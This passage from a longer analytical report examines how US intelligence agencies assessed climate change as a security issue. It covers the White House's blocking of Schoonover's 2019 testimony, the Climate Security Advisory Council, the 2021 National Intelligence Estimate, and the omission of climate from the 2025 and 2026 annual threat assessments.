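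### What the White House wanted to cut

The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on climate change and national security on 5 June 2019. One of its three witnesses was Rod Schoonover, a former chemistry professor who was then a senior analyst in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, one of the intelligence agencies. The clean text of his written testimony, *The National Security Implications of Climate Change* (2019), is 11 pages long and draws heavily on earlier work. His test for what counts as a security concern was almost the same as the one the Council used in 2008, and he repeated the Council's judgment that climate change alone was unlikely to make a state fail. He also reproduced the National Research Council's chain from climate stress to a security outcome.

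White House staff routinely review testimony by agency officials. Three White House offices objected to this testimony: the NSC, the Office of Management and Budget and the Office of Legislative Affairs. The marked-up draft, Schoonover's *Statement for the Record* (2019), has about 30 comments in the margins, which a budget official entered on 3 June, two days before the hearing. Most came from the NSC, but the two most consequential came from Legislative Affairs, whose staff wanted to cut sections that did not directly address the topic of the hearing.

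| Part of the testimony | What it covered | White House edit |
|---|---|---|
| The Bottom Line | Main judgments about security | Kept, with critical comments |
| Framework for Analysis | The security test and the chain of causes | Kept, with a question about the chain |
| Scientific Baseline | Sources, warming so far, projections, extreme weather, tipping points | Struck |
| Stresses to Human and Societal Systems | Effects on food, water, health and infrastructure, and some benefits | Struck |
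| National Security Implications | Instability, disputes over resources, migration, the Arctic, armed forces, climate surprises | Kept, with critical comments |
| Closing | Main uncertainties and a warning of possible catastrophe | Kept, with critical comments |

The staff therefore kept the security judgments and removed most of the science supporting them. A member of Congress who read the edited version would have learned that climate change could make weak states less stable, but not how much the world had warmed or how a warmer climate harms crops and water supplies. A graph of carbon dioxide levels over 800,000 years did remain in the passage on climate surprises.

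Two people familiar with the document told reporters that the NSC's notes were Happer's, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019). Waldman attributes some or all of them to him, and one commenter mentions having been born in India, as Happer was. A note on the draft's first page says the testimony "includes lots of climate alarm propaganda that is not science at all". Another note, next to the list of scientific sources, says "a consensus of peer reviewed literature has nothing to do with truth".

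The bureau refused to make the cuts. On 4 June Daniel Greenwood of the Office of Legislative Affairs wrote in an email that the testimony "focuses heavily on the science". He said his office could not clear it because it reflected neither the administration's position nor one the intelligence agencies had agreed on. The office let Schoonover give a five-minute oral summary but not file the written text. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The White House Suppressed Science from Congressional Testimony* (2019) suggests in places that a shortened statement went into the record, but according to most accounts the committee received no written statement from him.

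The other two witnesses, Peter Kiemel of the National Intelligence Council and an official from the Office of Naval Intelligence, did file statements. Kiemel wrote that climate was "just one of a multitude of factors" the agencies considered. Both men told the committee how a changing climate could worsen security problems, from disputes over fishing grounds to terrorists exploiting water shortages. The White House was evidently willing to let intelligence officers tell Congress that climate change mattered to security.

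Schoonover also said aloud some of what Legislative Affairs had wanted to cut, including that the Earth was "unequivocally" warming. The committee thus heard the central scientific claim but not the evidence behind it. Norman Ornstein, a scholar at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, said listeners could take an oral statement as one person's view, whereas written testimony more formally represents a department. He considered it normal for the White House to vet testimony but had never heard of officials blocking basic facts.

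Newspapers reported the story within three days. On 11 June, Adam Schiff, the committee's Democratic chairman, asked the bureau for documents and interviews. Schoonover resigned on 12 July and wrote in the New York Times at the end of the month, as Eos reported, that the White House had damaged the scientific integrity of the assessment and the independence of an intelligence agency.

### How good the objections were

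Greenwood was right that the agencies had not agreed on the text. According to a note at its end, the bureau produced it without coordinating with the others. But readers could see from the same note that the view was the bureau's own, so they were unlikely to mistake it for a joint judgment. Disagreement with the administration's position is a poor reason to block an intelligence analysis, because officials need analysts who can tell them when their position is wrong.

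The complaint about relevance is partly justified for the section on the scientific baseline. Intelligence analysts have no special knowledge of ocean temperatures, and Schoonover could have replaced several pages with a reference to NASA or the IPCC. The complaint applies less to the section on stresses, which covers how a drought turns into hunger or lost work. Previous research had shown that these intermediate steps are the part of an argument about climate and conflict that most needs explaining.

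Some of the NSC's criticism would have improved the testimony. One commenter noticed that Schoonover's opening judgment read as if climate change were the main cause of the coming trouble, though he later wrote that it would rarely be enough alone. The NSC also asked whether his chain of causes meant that climate was the primary cause of instability or one of many. Researchers on climate and conflict were debating the same questions. Schoonover's closing warning also needed more care. He saw few plausible futures without "significant—possibly catastrophic—harm", but gave no date or probability, and had written earlier that most studies projected limited damage to the world economy over 20 years.

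The objection about benefits is also partly right, because more carbon dioxide helps many plants grow, as the analysts had allowed in 2008. Schoonover's chart of stresses lists about two dozen harms, and he gave the benefits only two sentences, on plant growth and on melting glaciers that might ease water shortages for perhaps a billion people in Asia. But those sentences were in a section that Legislative Affairs wanted to strike, so the edited testimony would have mentioned the benefits even less. The NSC went much further, claiming that more carbon dioxide would be good for the world overall. Schoonover held the mainstream view that the harm would outweigh the benefits in most of the world.

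The commenters were right that nobody knew exactly how much the world would warm. Schoonover said so himself, and listed the strength of the warming effect first among the factors that would determine how much disruption followed. But the NSC offered its alternative with much more certainty than the evidence allowed, arguing that past warming pointed to a rise of 1 degree Celsius or less for each doubling of carbon dioxide. In its 2013 report, the IPCC had put the likely range at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees and judged anything below 1 degree extremely unlikely.

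Other objections were weak. Schoonover stated that extreme heat was becoming more common around the world, and a commenter replied that the highest temperature ever measured was in Death Valley in 1913. A single record can't show whether heatwaves are becoming more frequent. The commenter also wrote that carbon dioxide had been far higher for most of the Earth's history, which is true but is little help in predicting how farmers and governments will cope over the next 20 years.

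In the draft, Schoonover wrote that the climate was moving outside anything in human history, and the NSC pointed to the warm period around the year 1000, when the Norse settled Greenland. That comment may have led to the correction in the clean copy, which has "modern history" instead. The narrower claim was easier to defend, although the IPCC had found in 2013 that the latest 30 years were probably the Northern Hemisphere's warmest in 1,400 years.

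The remaining remark, about peer review, matters most for intelligence work. The commenter supported it by recalling that scholarly journals had praised planned economies before the Soviet Union collapsed. Experts can agree and be wrong, but analysts who cannot test the science need some way to choose between scientists. Schoonover asked afterwards where they should go if not to peer-reviewed journals and the government's own scientific agencies. The CIA's experience in 1974 supports him, since the agency had relied heavily on Bryson, who bypassed peer review.

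### The Climate Security Advisory Council

Six months after the hearing, Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 to set up a body connecting intelligence analysts with government scientists. Trump signed the act on 20 December 2019. Democrats controlled the House and Republicans the Senate, where the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, Jim Inhofe, had written a book calling global warming a hoax. The act still contained ten provisions on climate and security, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Given Authority To Defend Against Climate Change*.

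The law, titled *Climate Security Advisory Council* in the U.S. Code, requires the Director of National Intelligence to appoint the council's members. An official from the National Intelligence Council is the chair. Six members are the lead climate analysts from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the intelligence offices of the State and Energy Departments, and the office of the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. Three more come from federal bodies outside the intelligence community that predict the climate, observe the Earth or coordinate research on the global environment. The Director or the chair can add others.

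The members must meet at least four times a year to exchange data and agree on how to keep exchanging it. Congress also asked them to work out the best methods for analysing climate security, learn from the agencies' earlier attempts, and recommend how to train analysts. They must also look for signs that a country could soon become unstable or that American interests could soon be threatened, a task similar to the monitoring that the National Research Council had recommended in place of long-range forecasts. The law defines "climate security" as the effects of climate change on American security, allies, political stability and political violence, so the members have no mandate to judge the causes of warming.

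The council's design helps with the analysts' dependence on outside science. An analyst can ask a government scientist through a regular channel how reliable a rainfall projection is, without relying on personal contacts. But the design gives little protection against what happened to Schoonover. All the required members work for the executive branch, and the White House can pressure scientists at NASA as well as analysts at the State Department. Nothing in the law stops White House staff from blocking testimony. MEDEA, the earlier programme, had brought in scientists from outside the government, who had less to fear from an administration that disliked their findings.

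Congress also told the advisory council to make sure that the agencies were "adequately prioritizing climate change", which is an awkward task for a group meant to improve analysis. Even if its members found that climate was a minor factor in most countries, they would still have to make sure it got enough attention, and critics could reasonably call that political bias. Congress could have avoided the problem by asking the council only whether the agencies' attention matched the risk.

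The Director had to appoint the members within 90 days, by mid-March 2020, but they did not meet until 29 September. ODNI's *Congressional Notification* (2020) names Erin Sikorsky, the deputy director of the National Intelligence Council's long-range forecasting group, as chair. The civilian members came from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Geological Survey, and NASA was still choosing its representative. The advisory council later reviewed the 2021 estimate.

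Congress had given the council only four years. In December 2020 legislators added an annual report, and in 2022 they moved the expiry date from December 2023 to the end of 2025. The *Climate Security Intelligence Act of 2022* (2022), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would have made the council permanent. Congress instead brought the expiry forward by a year, to 31 December 2024, in the intelligence act it passed with the defence bill of December 2023 (Conger, 2023, *Climate Security Provisions in the FY24 National Defense Authorization Act*).

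## The 2021 estimate: method, judgments and criticism

On 27 January 2021, a week after taking office, President Biden signed an executive order that gave the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to prepare an estimate on "the national and economic security impacts of climate change" (quoted by Janes). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet Prioritizing Climate in Foreign Policy and National Security* (2021), the Director, Avril Haines, signed the estimate on 20 October, almost five months after the deadline. Her office published it the next day, shortly before a UN climate conference in Glasgow.

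The National Intelligence Council's *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security* (2021) was the first National Intelligence Estimate on climate change, and ODNI (2021) presented it as the consensus view of all 18 US intelligence agencies. In the Harvard Gazette's *How climate change will impact national security* (2021), Calder Walton, who helps run an intelligence research project at Harvard, called that agreement a milestone in such a polarised country. Officials said policymakers would also get a classified version, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Climate change threatens global security*, so outside critics have probably not seen everything the agencies wrote.

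The president's order requesting the estimate already described climate change as an existential threat. In April The Washington Times (2021) pointed out that Haines had avoided that phrase in her testimony to Congress. Fred Fleitz, a former CIA officer, accused the agencies of politicising their work to please Biden, though he was glad they had not adopted the president's language. Peter Hoekstra, who had led the fight against a climate estimate in 2007, complained again about "bugs and bunnies". The Council therefore had good reason to show which conclusions came from scientists and which were its own.

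### Scope and science

The analysts looked ahead to 2040 and assessed only geopolitical effects abroad, leaving out the American homeland and military bases. This was established practice by then. The National Intelligence Council had excluded the homeland from its 2016 memorandum, and Peter Kiemel had told Congress in a 2019 statement for the US Intelligence Community that the agencies did not assess direct effects there. In 2008, though, Fingar had discussed effects on the United States at some length.

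The exclusion suits agencies that study foreign countries, but the president's order had no such limit. The order also covered economic security, which the analysts addressed mainly in a one-page annex that gives no estimate of the economic cost. They wrote that the effects on the world economy up to 2040 were highly uncertain because economic models differ so much in their assumptions. They added that many experts thought the models underestimated the risks, "possibly greatly", because they omit things that are hard to quantify.

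The analysts took their scientific baseline from the IPCC, the US National Climate Assessment and the federal science agencies. They accepted that warming since pre-industrial times had reached 1.1 degrees Celsius, would most likely reach 1.5 degrees around 2030 and would pass 2 degrees around mid-century if emissions stayed on their current course. They also assumed that no world event would devastate industry and permanently cut emissions.

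Federal scientists supplied the data and the modelling. Scientists from NASA, the National Science Foundation and five other federal bodies on the Climate Security Advisory Council, which Congress had created in 2019, then reviewed the scientific content, covering both observed effects and projections. The analysts therefore had a much closer connection to the people who ran the models than in 2008, when the National Intelligence Council bought a summary of the science from a research institute. The National Intelligence Council mentions no comparable outside review of the political analysis, where the evidence was weaker.

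### Four confidence ratings instead of one

The 2008 assessment had a single confidence level, low to moderate. In 2021 the analysts gave separate ratings and said whose they were.

| Subject | Who rated it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature over the next two decades | Federal scientists | High |
| Regional extreme weather and other effects | Federal scientists | Moderate |
| Pace of the move away from fossil fuels | Intelligence agencies | Moderate, and lower after 2030 |
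| Effects on American security, and where and when tensions arise | Intelligence agencies | Low to moderate |

An annex on climate models, by the Energy Department official who coordinated the government's modelling, helps explain the first two ratings. Scientists test a model by starting it several decades in the past and comparing its results with instrument records. The models reproduce continental warming well but are less accurate on coastal rainfall, the details of retreating Arctic ice and storm damage. This is partly because a model divides the Earth into cells and cannot show anything much smaller than a cell. In 1990 the cells were about 400 kilometres wide, too coarse to show a hurricane hitting a city. By 2021 most centres used 25-kilometre cells. Political analysts usually need to know about one river basin or farming region, so they depend on the projections that scientists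 trust less.

The agencies had moderate confidence in their energy forecast because energy systems have always changed slowly. But technological breakthroughs are hard to predict, and new policies and investment could speed up the change after 2030. The agencies were least confident about security because the outcome depends on what people and governments decide, and because nobody has a good way to connect models of climate and weather with models of society.

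Separate ratings for the science and the agencies' judgments let readers avoid the common mistake of reading doubt about politics and energy as doubt about warming. When the estimate came out, The Washington Times (2021) reported that analysts had only moderate or low confidence in many of the findings. It quoted the agencies' two ratings but left out the scientists' high confidence in rising temperatures. Readers could check the estimate to see what the doubt was about, which readers of Fingar's 2008 statement could not easily do.

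The ratings also show what kind of research would help. A more detailed rainfall model could raise the second rating but have almost no effect on the fourth. If solar power spreads faster than expected, analysts can revise their energy forecast and whatever depends on it without reconsidering how much the world has warmed.

The fourth rating is still too broad, since it covers subjects as different as Arctic shipping and Guatemalan harvests. The analysts wrote that states "almost certainly" would compete more in the Arctic, which means a probability of at least 95 per cent on the agencies' scale, yet their confidence in judgments of this kind was low to moderate. The National Intelligence University had warned against combining the two in this way. Presumably the analysts knew a good deal about Arctic competition, which was already under way, and much less about where a drought would lead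 to riots. They should have rated their confidence in these judgments separately.

### Who cuts emissions, and who pays

Fingar's 2008 statement devoted one disputed sentence to the security effects of climate policy. In 2021 the Council made them the subject of its first key judgment and gave them nearly half of the discussion.

The analysts expected governments to argue more about how fast to cut emissions, who should act first and who should pay. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. Developing countries complained that rich ones had not provided the $100 billion a year promised by 2020. By the summer of 2021, more than 90 countries had updated their targets, but few had written them into law or worked out how to meet them. The analysts thought most countries would put off large cuts and count on later inventions, especially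 ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

The analysts judged that countries were "unlikely" to meet the Paris goals, which on the agencies' scale means a 20 to 45 per cent chance of success. That seems high given that they expected warming to reach 1.5 degrees by about 2030, although the agreement also has a looser goal of staying well below 2 degrees.

They also foresaw trade disputes. The European Union was planning a charge on imports from countries with weaker climate rules, which China, India, Russia and others called protectionism. China controlled more than half of the world's capacity to process many of the minerals used in batteries, solar panels and wind turbines. More than 20 countries earned over half of their export revenue from fossil fuels, and Algeria, Chad, Iraq and Nigeria had the most to lose among them from falling prices. A successful move to clean energy could therefore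 weaken some governments even if they suffered no damage from the weather.

This part of the estimate is closest to the agencies' normal work, because governments take these decisions deliberately and may hide their reasons. The analysts wrote that some countries, which they did not name, were making climate pledges to mask a lack of seriousness. They also explained how two governments made their targets look better. Russia measures its cuts from 1990, before its economy collapsed, and Brazil raised its figure for 2005 emissions, the baseline for its target. Walton thought spies and satellites would be a natural way to find out whether China was telling the truth about its emissions. In the published text, the analysts mostly cite open sources such as the International Energy Agency, so it is hard to tell how much secret intelligence contributed.

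### Disputes across borders

The second key judgment is that the physical effects of climate change will probably worsen disputes between states. The analysts were most certain about the Arctic, where melting ice was opening shipping routes that could cut the journey between Europe and Asia by about 40 per cent for some vessels. They expected competition there to be mainly economic, and the risk of miscalculation to rise "modestly" by 2040 as more commercial and military ships arrived. They judged open conflict unlikely because of the harsh conditions and existing forums for cooperation.

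On water, the analysts named places at high risk but admitted that the forecasts were not precise enough to pinpoint flashpoints. Pakistan irrigates much of its land from rivers that flow through India first, and it needs Indian data to warn villages of floods. Chinese dams on the Mekong threaten farming and fishing in Cambodia and Vietnam. Nearly half of the world's 263 international river basins have no agreement on joint management. Like Burrows in 2008, the analysts seem to have thought that the risk of conflict depends on institutions for managing rivers jointly.

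The 2021 estimate said migration across borders would probably increase but declined to estimate how many people would move, because people migrate for several reasons at once and regional climate models are uncertain. A White House report published the same day, however, cited an estimate of up to 143 million people moving for climate reasons by 2050 in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

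The most unusual subject is solar geoengineering, cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, such as by releasing fine particles high in the atmosphere as volcanoes do. The analysts saw a growing risk that one country would try this alone if it thought other efforts to limit warming had failed. The attempt might alter the weather elsewhere, and other countries might blame that country for a disaster even if it was not responsible. Researchers in several countries were studying the techniques, and no international body regulated them. A government that decides to alter the climate, perhaps in secret, has a capability and an intent, and intelligence agencies can investigate both with their usual methods.

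### Eleven countries and two regions

The third key judgment is that the physical effects will hit developing countries hardest and increase the potential for instability "and possibly internal conflict" there. The agencies named 11 countries of great concern: Afghanistan, Burma (Myanmar), India, Pakistan, North Korea, Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Nicaragua, Colombia and Iraq. They added two regions, Central Africa and the small island states of the Pacific.

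The analysts chose countries that were highly vulnerable to the physical effects and lacked the money or the governance to adapt. In Central America, for example, droughts and excessive rain had ruined maize and bean crops for five years in a row, and a UN study projected that yields in Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua would fall significantly. Poor farmers make up 30 per cent of the region's working population. The analysts expected some of them to move to cities that already had high unemployment and growing slums, and others to leave for the American border. Aid could help, but corruption and weak infrastructure would probably hinder it.

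This sequence does not require a war. The wording about conflict is consistent with earlier research, which had found the last step, from hardship to violence, to be the least certain. The Council was also more careful about causes than Fingar was when he wrote about Africa in 2008.

The cautious wording makes some judgments almost impossible to test. The analysts wrote that climate change was "likely to increase the risk of instability" in Central Africa. Strictly, this means a 55 to 80 per cent chance that the risk will rise by an unstated amount. Neither a coup in the region nor 20 years of stability would show whether the judgment was right.

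The list is also surprising because it includes no African country among the 11, although in 2008 the analysts had called sub-Saharan Africa the most vulnerable region. Nigeria appears in the discussion only as an oil exporter. The Council did not explain the change. Perhaps "concern" reflected a country's importance to the United States as well as its vulnerability, since three of the 11 have nuclear weapons and four are in Central America and the Caribbean, near the United States. If the Council did consider importance, it should have said so, because an aid agency could mistake the list for a ranking of need.

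### What would change the assessment

In an annex the analysts described four developments that would alter their main judgments.

- A breakthrough in clean energy or carbon removal, such as working nuclear fusion, would undermine the judgment that the world was moving too slowly to limit warming to 1.5 degrees.
- A global climate disaster, or clear evidence that one was near, might make governments cooperate instead of arguing about who was responsible.
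- Open military action in the Arctic, especially by a state from outside the region, would challenge the view that conflict there was unlikely.
- A geoengineering scheme that cooled the planet without disrupting the weather would challenge the view that acting alone would cause a backlash.

This is good practice because officials can watch for these developments, and analysts who have named them in advance will find it harder to explain them away. But all four concern the first two key judgments, and none would test the third, on instability in poor countries, although the agencies had least confidence in judgments of that kind. The analysts could have written, for example, that they would reconsider if several of the 11 countries went through severe droughts without serious unrest.

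### Extreme outcomes

The Council wrote that it knew of small minorities of scientists who deny that climate change exists or who expect it to threaten humanity's survival soon, and that it did not rely on either group. It was right not to base its main forecast on either view, but the two deserve different treatment. Decades of measurements contradict the claim that climate change does not exist. Most scientists consider a near-term catastrophe improbable, and intelligence agencies routinely study such outcomes because their job is to prevent surprises.

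Tipping points are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. The main discussion has one sentence on them, which says the risks could become catastrophic above 2 degrees of warming. The rest is in the annexes. According to the modelling annex, scientists cannot yet say when any part of the system will approach a tipping point. The annex on changes to the assessment mentions faster melting in Greenland and Antarctica, which could threaten hundreds of millions of people on the coasts. It also mentions a collapse of the Atlantic current that carries warm water north, which could change North Atlantic air temperatures by more than 7 degrees.

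Even there, the analysts treated such events mainly as news that might shock governments into working together. They did not ask what would happen if the current failed and governments still did not cooperate, or which countries would suffer most.

The Council had a partial defence for leaving out a severe case. Its analysts expected the world to pass 2 degrees only around the middle of the century, after the estimate's horizon of 2040, and they could hardly give odds that scientists could not. But a stress test does not need odds, and the National Research Council had recommended such tests to the agencies in 2012. Six months before the estimate, ODNI had published something similar in its *Global Trends* report. In one scenario, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, damaged fisheries, poor harvests and hoarding led to a global famine by the early 2030s. The estimate could have included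 a severe case like this within its horizon, clearly marked as a test and not a forecast.

*Redefining Security*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a related criticism of a chart at the front of the estimate, which shows risks to American interests rising steadily until 2040. The chart suggests the emergency will build gradually, but extreme weather could disrupt supplies of food, energy or medicine before 2040 with little warning, even if no tipping point is reached.

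### How the choices differed from 2008

| | 2008 assessment | 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | Members of Congress | President Biden |
| Publication | Secret, with a public statement by the Council's chairman | Public, with a separate classified version |
| Horizon | 2030 | 2040 |
| Science | Mainly the IPCC, summarised by a research institute | IPCC and US government reports, reviewed by federal scientists |
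| The United States itself | Included | Excluded, apart from brief remarks |
| Countries | About 60 compared, names secret | 11 countries and two regions named |
| Confidence | One rating | Four ratings |
| Climate policy as a source of risk | One disputed sentence | First key judgment |
| Extreme outcomes | Some mention of tipping points | Mostly in annexes |

Larry Hanauer of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance said the two documents reached many of the same conclusions, according to Defense One's *A Quartet of Warnings Highlight Climate-Related Threats* (2021). The larger difference for outsiders is that they can compare the 2021 judgments about named countries with later events, which they cannot do for 2008. However, Levy and colleagues published the formula and tables behind their part of the 2008 work, while the Council explained its 2021 choice of 11 countries in a couple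 of sentences.

### The critics

Politicians and officials tended to find in the estimate what they already believed. Adam Schiff, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, welcomed it in a statement on YubaNet (2021) that began by calling climate change an existential threat. The Washington Times emphasised that the estimate did not endorse that idea. An unnamed official in the White House's *Background Press Call on Climate Security* (2021) said that the estimate and three companion reports showed why countries had to act at Glasgow, but twice declined to discuss the evidence in the estimate. An official who had helped to write the estimate described it more modestly, as a warning to policymakers and not a set of solutions, according to an article that Energy Bulletin reprinted.

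The text shows little sign that the agencies bent their judgments to suit the president. They did not adopt his strongest language, they published their low confidence, and they doubted that the world would meet the goals he was about to promote. They came closest to advocacy in the third key judgment, where they wrote that the challenges would become harder to manage "without concerted effort to reduce emissions and cap warming". Climate science supports that statement, but the statement concerns policy more than foreign governments, so a sceptical reader could reasonably ask why it was in a key judgment.

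The most detailed criticism came from people who wanted a stronger warning. In Just Security's *Getting Climate Intelligence Right*, former senior intelligence officers once responsible for climate analysis wrote that the estimate was almost certainly too conservative about the scale of the risk and how quickly shocks could arrive. They noted that the list of countries left out Iran, Algeria and Turkey, which had all seen climate-linked instability that summer. They also complained that the judgment about "massive" effects on the United States did not appear until the last paragraph, and that the Council had overlooked how people make themselves more vulnerable, for example by moving to the coast.

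Some of this criticism is unfair. The analysts did write that drought, heat and poor water management would increase the risk of instability in Iran, and they listed Algeria among the countries most at risk from falling fuel prices. They also noted that Bangladesh, where a tenth of the population lives on exposed coasts, would add more than 20 million people by 2040. The discussion does not mention Turkey, but one summer of unrest is weak evidence about the next 20 years. The former officers compared the estimate with their own organisation's more alarming projections, but that comparison can't show which is right.

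The complaint about the estimate's treatment of the United States is stronger. The analysts had no basis for calling homeland effects massive if those effects were outside the scope, and if they did have a basis, the judgment was too important to leave until the end.

Rod Schoonover, whose written testimony the White House had blocked in 2019, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the estimate built usefully on earlier work but lacked an opening statement of how serious and immediate the risks were. Analysts with low to moderate confidence had good reason not to write one. Fingar had warned that agencies tend to overstate dangers to get attention, and a dramatic first line would have been the part everyone quoted. Even with that uncertainty, the Council could have described the possible damage plainly and then explained how unsure it was that the damage would occur.

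Schoonover and Eilish Zembilci made a more specific criticism in *New National Intelligence Estimate on Climate Change Underplays the Role of Food*, written for CSIS, a Washington research institute. They found that the analysts usually mentioned food together with energy and water, and discussed harvests mainly in terms of drought and rain, although climate change also affects pests and plant diseases. In early 2020 East Africa and nearby regions had the worst locust outbreak in 25 years, and the UN's food agency attributed about 9 per cent of crop and livestock losses between 2008 and 2018 to pests, diseases and infestations. The estimate also has little on how bad weather disrupts the international food trade. Because of these gaps, Schoonover and Zembilci thought the estimate might only partly answer the president's request.

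In the Council's defence, the agencies had published a separate assessment of global food security in 2015, and this estimate was about geopolitics. *Redefining Security* accepts that the narrow picture was accurate and that the agencies' mandate is to analyse threats, not to decide what American interests should be. But the food trade is also geopolitical. The analysts called Egypt less exposed to climate change than many countries. That may be true of its own weather, but Egypt imports a great deal of wheat, and in 2010 drought and fires in Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan helped push up the world price. More expensive bread added to the discontent before the Egyptian uprising of 2011, though, as with Syria, it is hard to say how much difference it made.

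A method that assesses each country by its own exposure and capacity to adapt will tend to miss the danger of a rise in grain prices caused by events in other countries. American intelligence agencies had known about this danger since the poor Soviet harvest of 1972. They were also well placed to study it, because export bans can raise grain prices and governments often plan them in secret.

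## Climate leaves the annual threat assessment, 2025 and 2026, and what other governments did

The 2021 estimate was a one-off report, but Congress receives an assessment of the threats facing the country every year. The Director of National Intelligence used part of that annual assessment to warn about climate change in almost every year from 2009 until March 2025, when the warnings stopped.

### The warnings of 2009 to 2024

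*Annual Threat Assessment of the Intelligence Community* (Blair, 2009) repeated the main conclusions of the secret climate assessment that the agencies had finished eight months earlier. Dennis Blair, then the Director of National Intelligence, told senators that climate change "will affect Americans in major ways", even though it was not a threat in the traditional sense (quoted in Sikorsky, 2025, *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate*). Erin Sikorsky, who had chaired the Climate Security Advisory Council and now directs the Center for Climate and Security, has inside knowledge of this work and also campaigns for it.

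Analysts never settled on where in the assessment to put a threat with no actor behind it. In 2009 they put climate under "Environmental Security", along with energy, health and population. A year later it had its own section. CNAS's *Intelligence Assessments & Climate Change* (2010) attributes this change to the National Intelligence Council's work in the meantime. The Center for Climate and Security lists three pages on climate in the 2010 assessment and one in 2011. Blair's successor, James Clapper, later moved it to a section on natural resources. In 2016, according to the Center, he linked climate change to a world in which "unpredictable instability" had become normal.

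The annual threat assessment's coverage of climate changed little during Trump's first term. In 2017 the analysts covered heatwaves, pollution, water shortages and the loss of species. In 2018 they wrote that these trends were "likely to fuel economic and social discontent—and possibly upheaval—through 2018". In 2019, the year White House staff blocked Rod Schoonover's written testimony, the Director, Dan Coats, still told Congress that climate change was likely to increase competition for resources. The 2024 assessment listed climate change as a major challenge for American security, according to Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs*.

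Congress rarely learned anything new from these passages. The 2018 sentence forecast the effects of slow trends only through the end of that year, presumably because the document covered only that period, and "possibly upheaval" could apply to almost any year. Analysts tended to repeat themselves because they had to write every spring about a process that takes decades. In 2025 Congress therefore lost a regular sign that the agencies were still working on the subject and an occasion to question them about it, rather than a precise forecast.

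### King and Gabbard

Tulsi Gabbard, whom Trump had appointed Director, presented the 2025 assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 25 March. Most of the questions concerned a group chat in which senior officials had discussed an attack in Yemen with a journalist present by mistake. Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, raised the chat and then climate. "Has global climate change been solved?" he asked, according to CNN's *Senate Select Intelligence Committee Hearing To Examine Worldwide Threats* (2025).

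Gabbard said the agencies had focused on the most extreme and critical direct threats. They knew about events in the environment and how these might affect operations, she said, but that awareness was "a given" for intelligence officers. King replied that under Trump's first administration the agencies had linked climate change to migration, famine and political violence, and asked who had decided to leave it out. Gabbard said she had told her staff to focus on the most critical threats. When King asked whether she had also told them to say nothing about climate change, she answered, "I don't recall giving that instruction." Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* reported this as a denial, which goes further than her answer.

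King also told her that this was his 13th year on the committee and that all 11 earlier reports had mentioned climate change. He joined in 2013, and there were only 11 reports in his 12 earlier years because the agencies published no assessment in 2020.

Other counts differ because they start from different years. *Senator questions climate's omission from threats list* (Davidson, 2025) called the 2025 omission the first in a decade, but climate had been included for longer than that. An opinion article, *Angus King is right on climate change threat* (2025), traces the mentions back to a "2008 edition" of the annual assessment. It seems to have confused that document with the separate climate assessment that Fingar presented to Congress in June 2008, which matches the sentence it quotes. Axios counted from "at least 2009". King's 11 reports and those of 2009, 2010 and 2011 account for 14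 of the 15 that the agencies published between 2009 and 2024. The other is from 2012, and it doesn't affect the counts that start in 2013 or say "over a decade".

King overstated the record when he said every report had called climate change a significant threat to national security. The analysts had often been more guarded, beginning with Blair's remark in 2009 that it was not a threat in the usual sense.

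### What stayed in

The 2025 assessment does not contain the words "climate change". ODNI arranged the threats "by actor or perpetrator", which left little room for dangers that could not be tied to a government or group. Criminals and terrorists came first, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Even Covid-19 appeared as part of the threat from China. The analysts discussed Beijing's censorship of doctors in Wuhan, its refusal to help establish where the virus came from, and its hold on medical supplies, but not how likely another pandemic was.

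One physical effect of warming did enter the assessment this way. In the pages on China, the analysts wrote that "melting sea ice" was opening the Arctic to shipping and energy companies. As Sikorsky pointed out, their separate passage on Russia and the Arctic does not mention ice or a changing environment. In that passage, they wrote that Russia hoped to profit from "expected increases in maritime trade", without explaining why anyone expected them.

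In 2026 ODNI organised the assessment by type of threat and by region instead of by actor, which made room for dangers that nobody intends. The analysts mentioned Ebola and mpox spreading to new parts of Africa, the accidental release of germs from laboratories, and the need for humans to keep control of AI. They still did not use the words "climate change", but in the section on migration they wrote that extreme weather was likely to go on driving people from poor countries, "particularly in Central America", by damaging their economies and food supplies. The 2025 assessment had no such sentence. The agencies had said something similar about Guatemala and Honduras in 2021, which suggests that some analysts were still thinking about the problem, or at least still believed the earlier conclusion.

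On the Arctic, however, the 2026 assessment is less informative than its predecessor. Its section on the region describes 42 Russian icebreakers and Chinese plans for a "Polar Silk Road" as shipping lanes "become more accessible", but no longer mentions the melting ice. Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, noted that a reader would never learn why so many countries were interested. Without knowing that the ice is retreating because the region is warming, a reader has no reason to expect access to grow and no way to judge whether the lanes will stay open.

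### Is leaving it out defensible?

A short document about the coming year cannot cover everything, and climate change alters little from year to year. Analysts had already published an estimate that looks ahead to 2040, and the IPCC covers the science. In the foreword to the 2026 assessment, ODNI warned against thinking that "every problem in the world directly threatens us". Joshua Rovner, who is not a climate sceptic, takes a similar view and wants intelligence agencies to stay out of broad climate surveys.

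There is also some evidence that Gabbard's test was more than a pretext, because in one case it worked against the president. Trump had called the flow of fentanyl from Canada an extraordinary threat and used it to justify tariffs, but the 2025 assessment does not mention Canadian fentanyl. When Senator Martin Heinrich asked why, Gabbard said the analysts had kept to the most extreme threats, the same answer she was about to give King.

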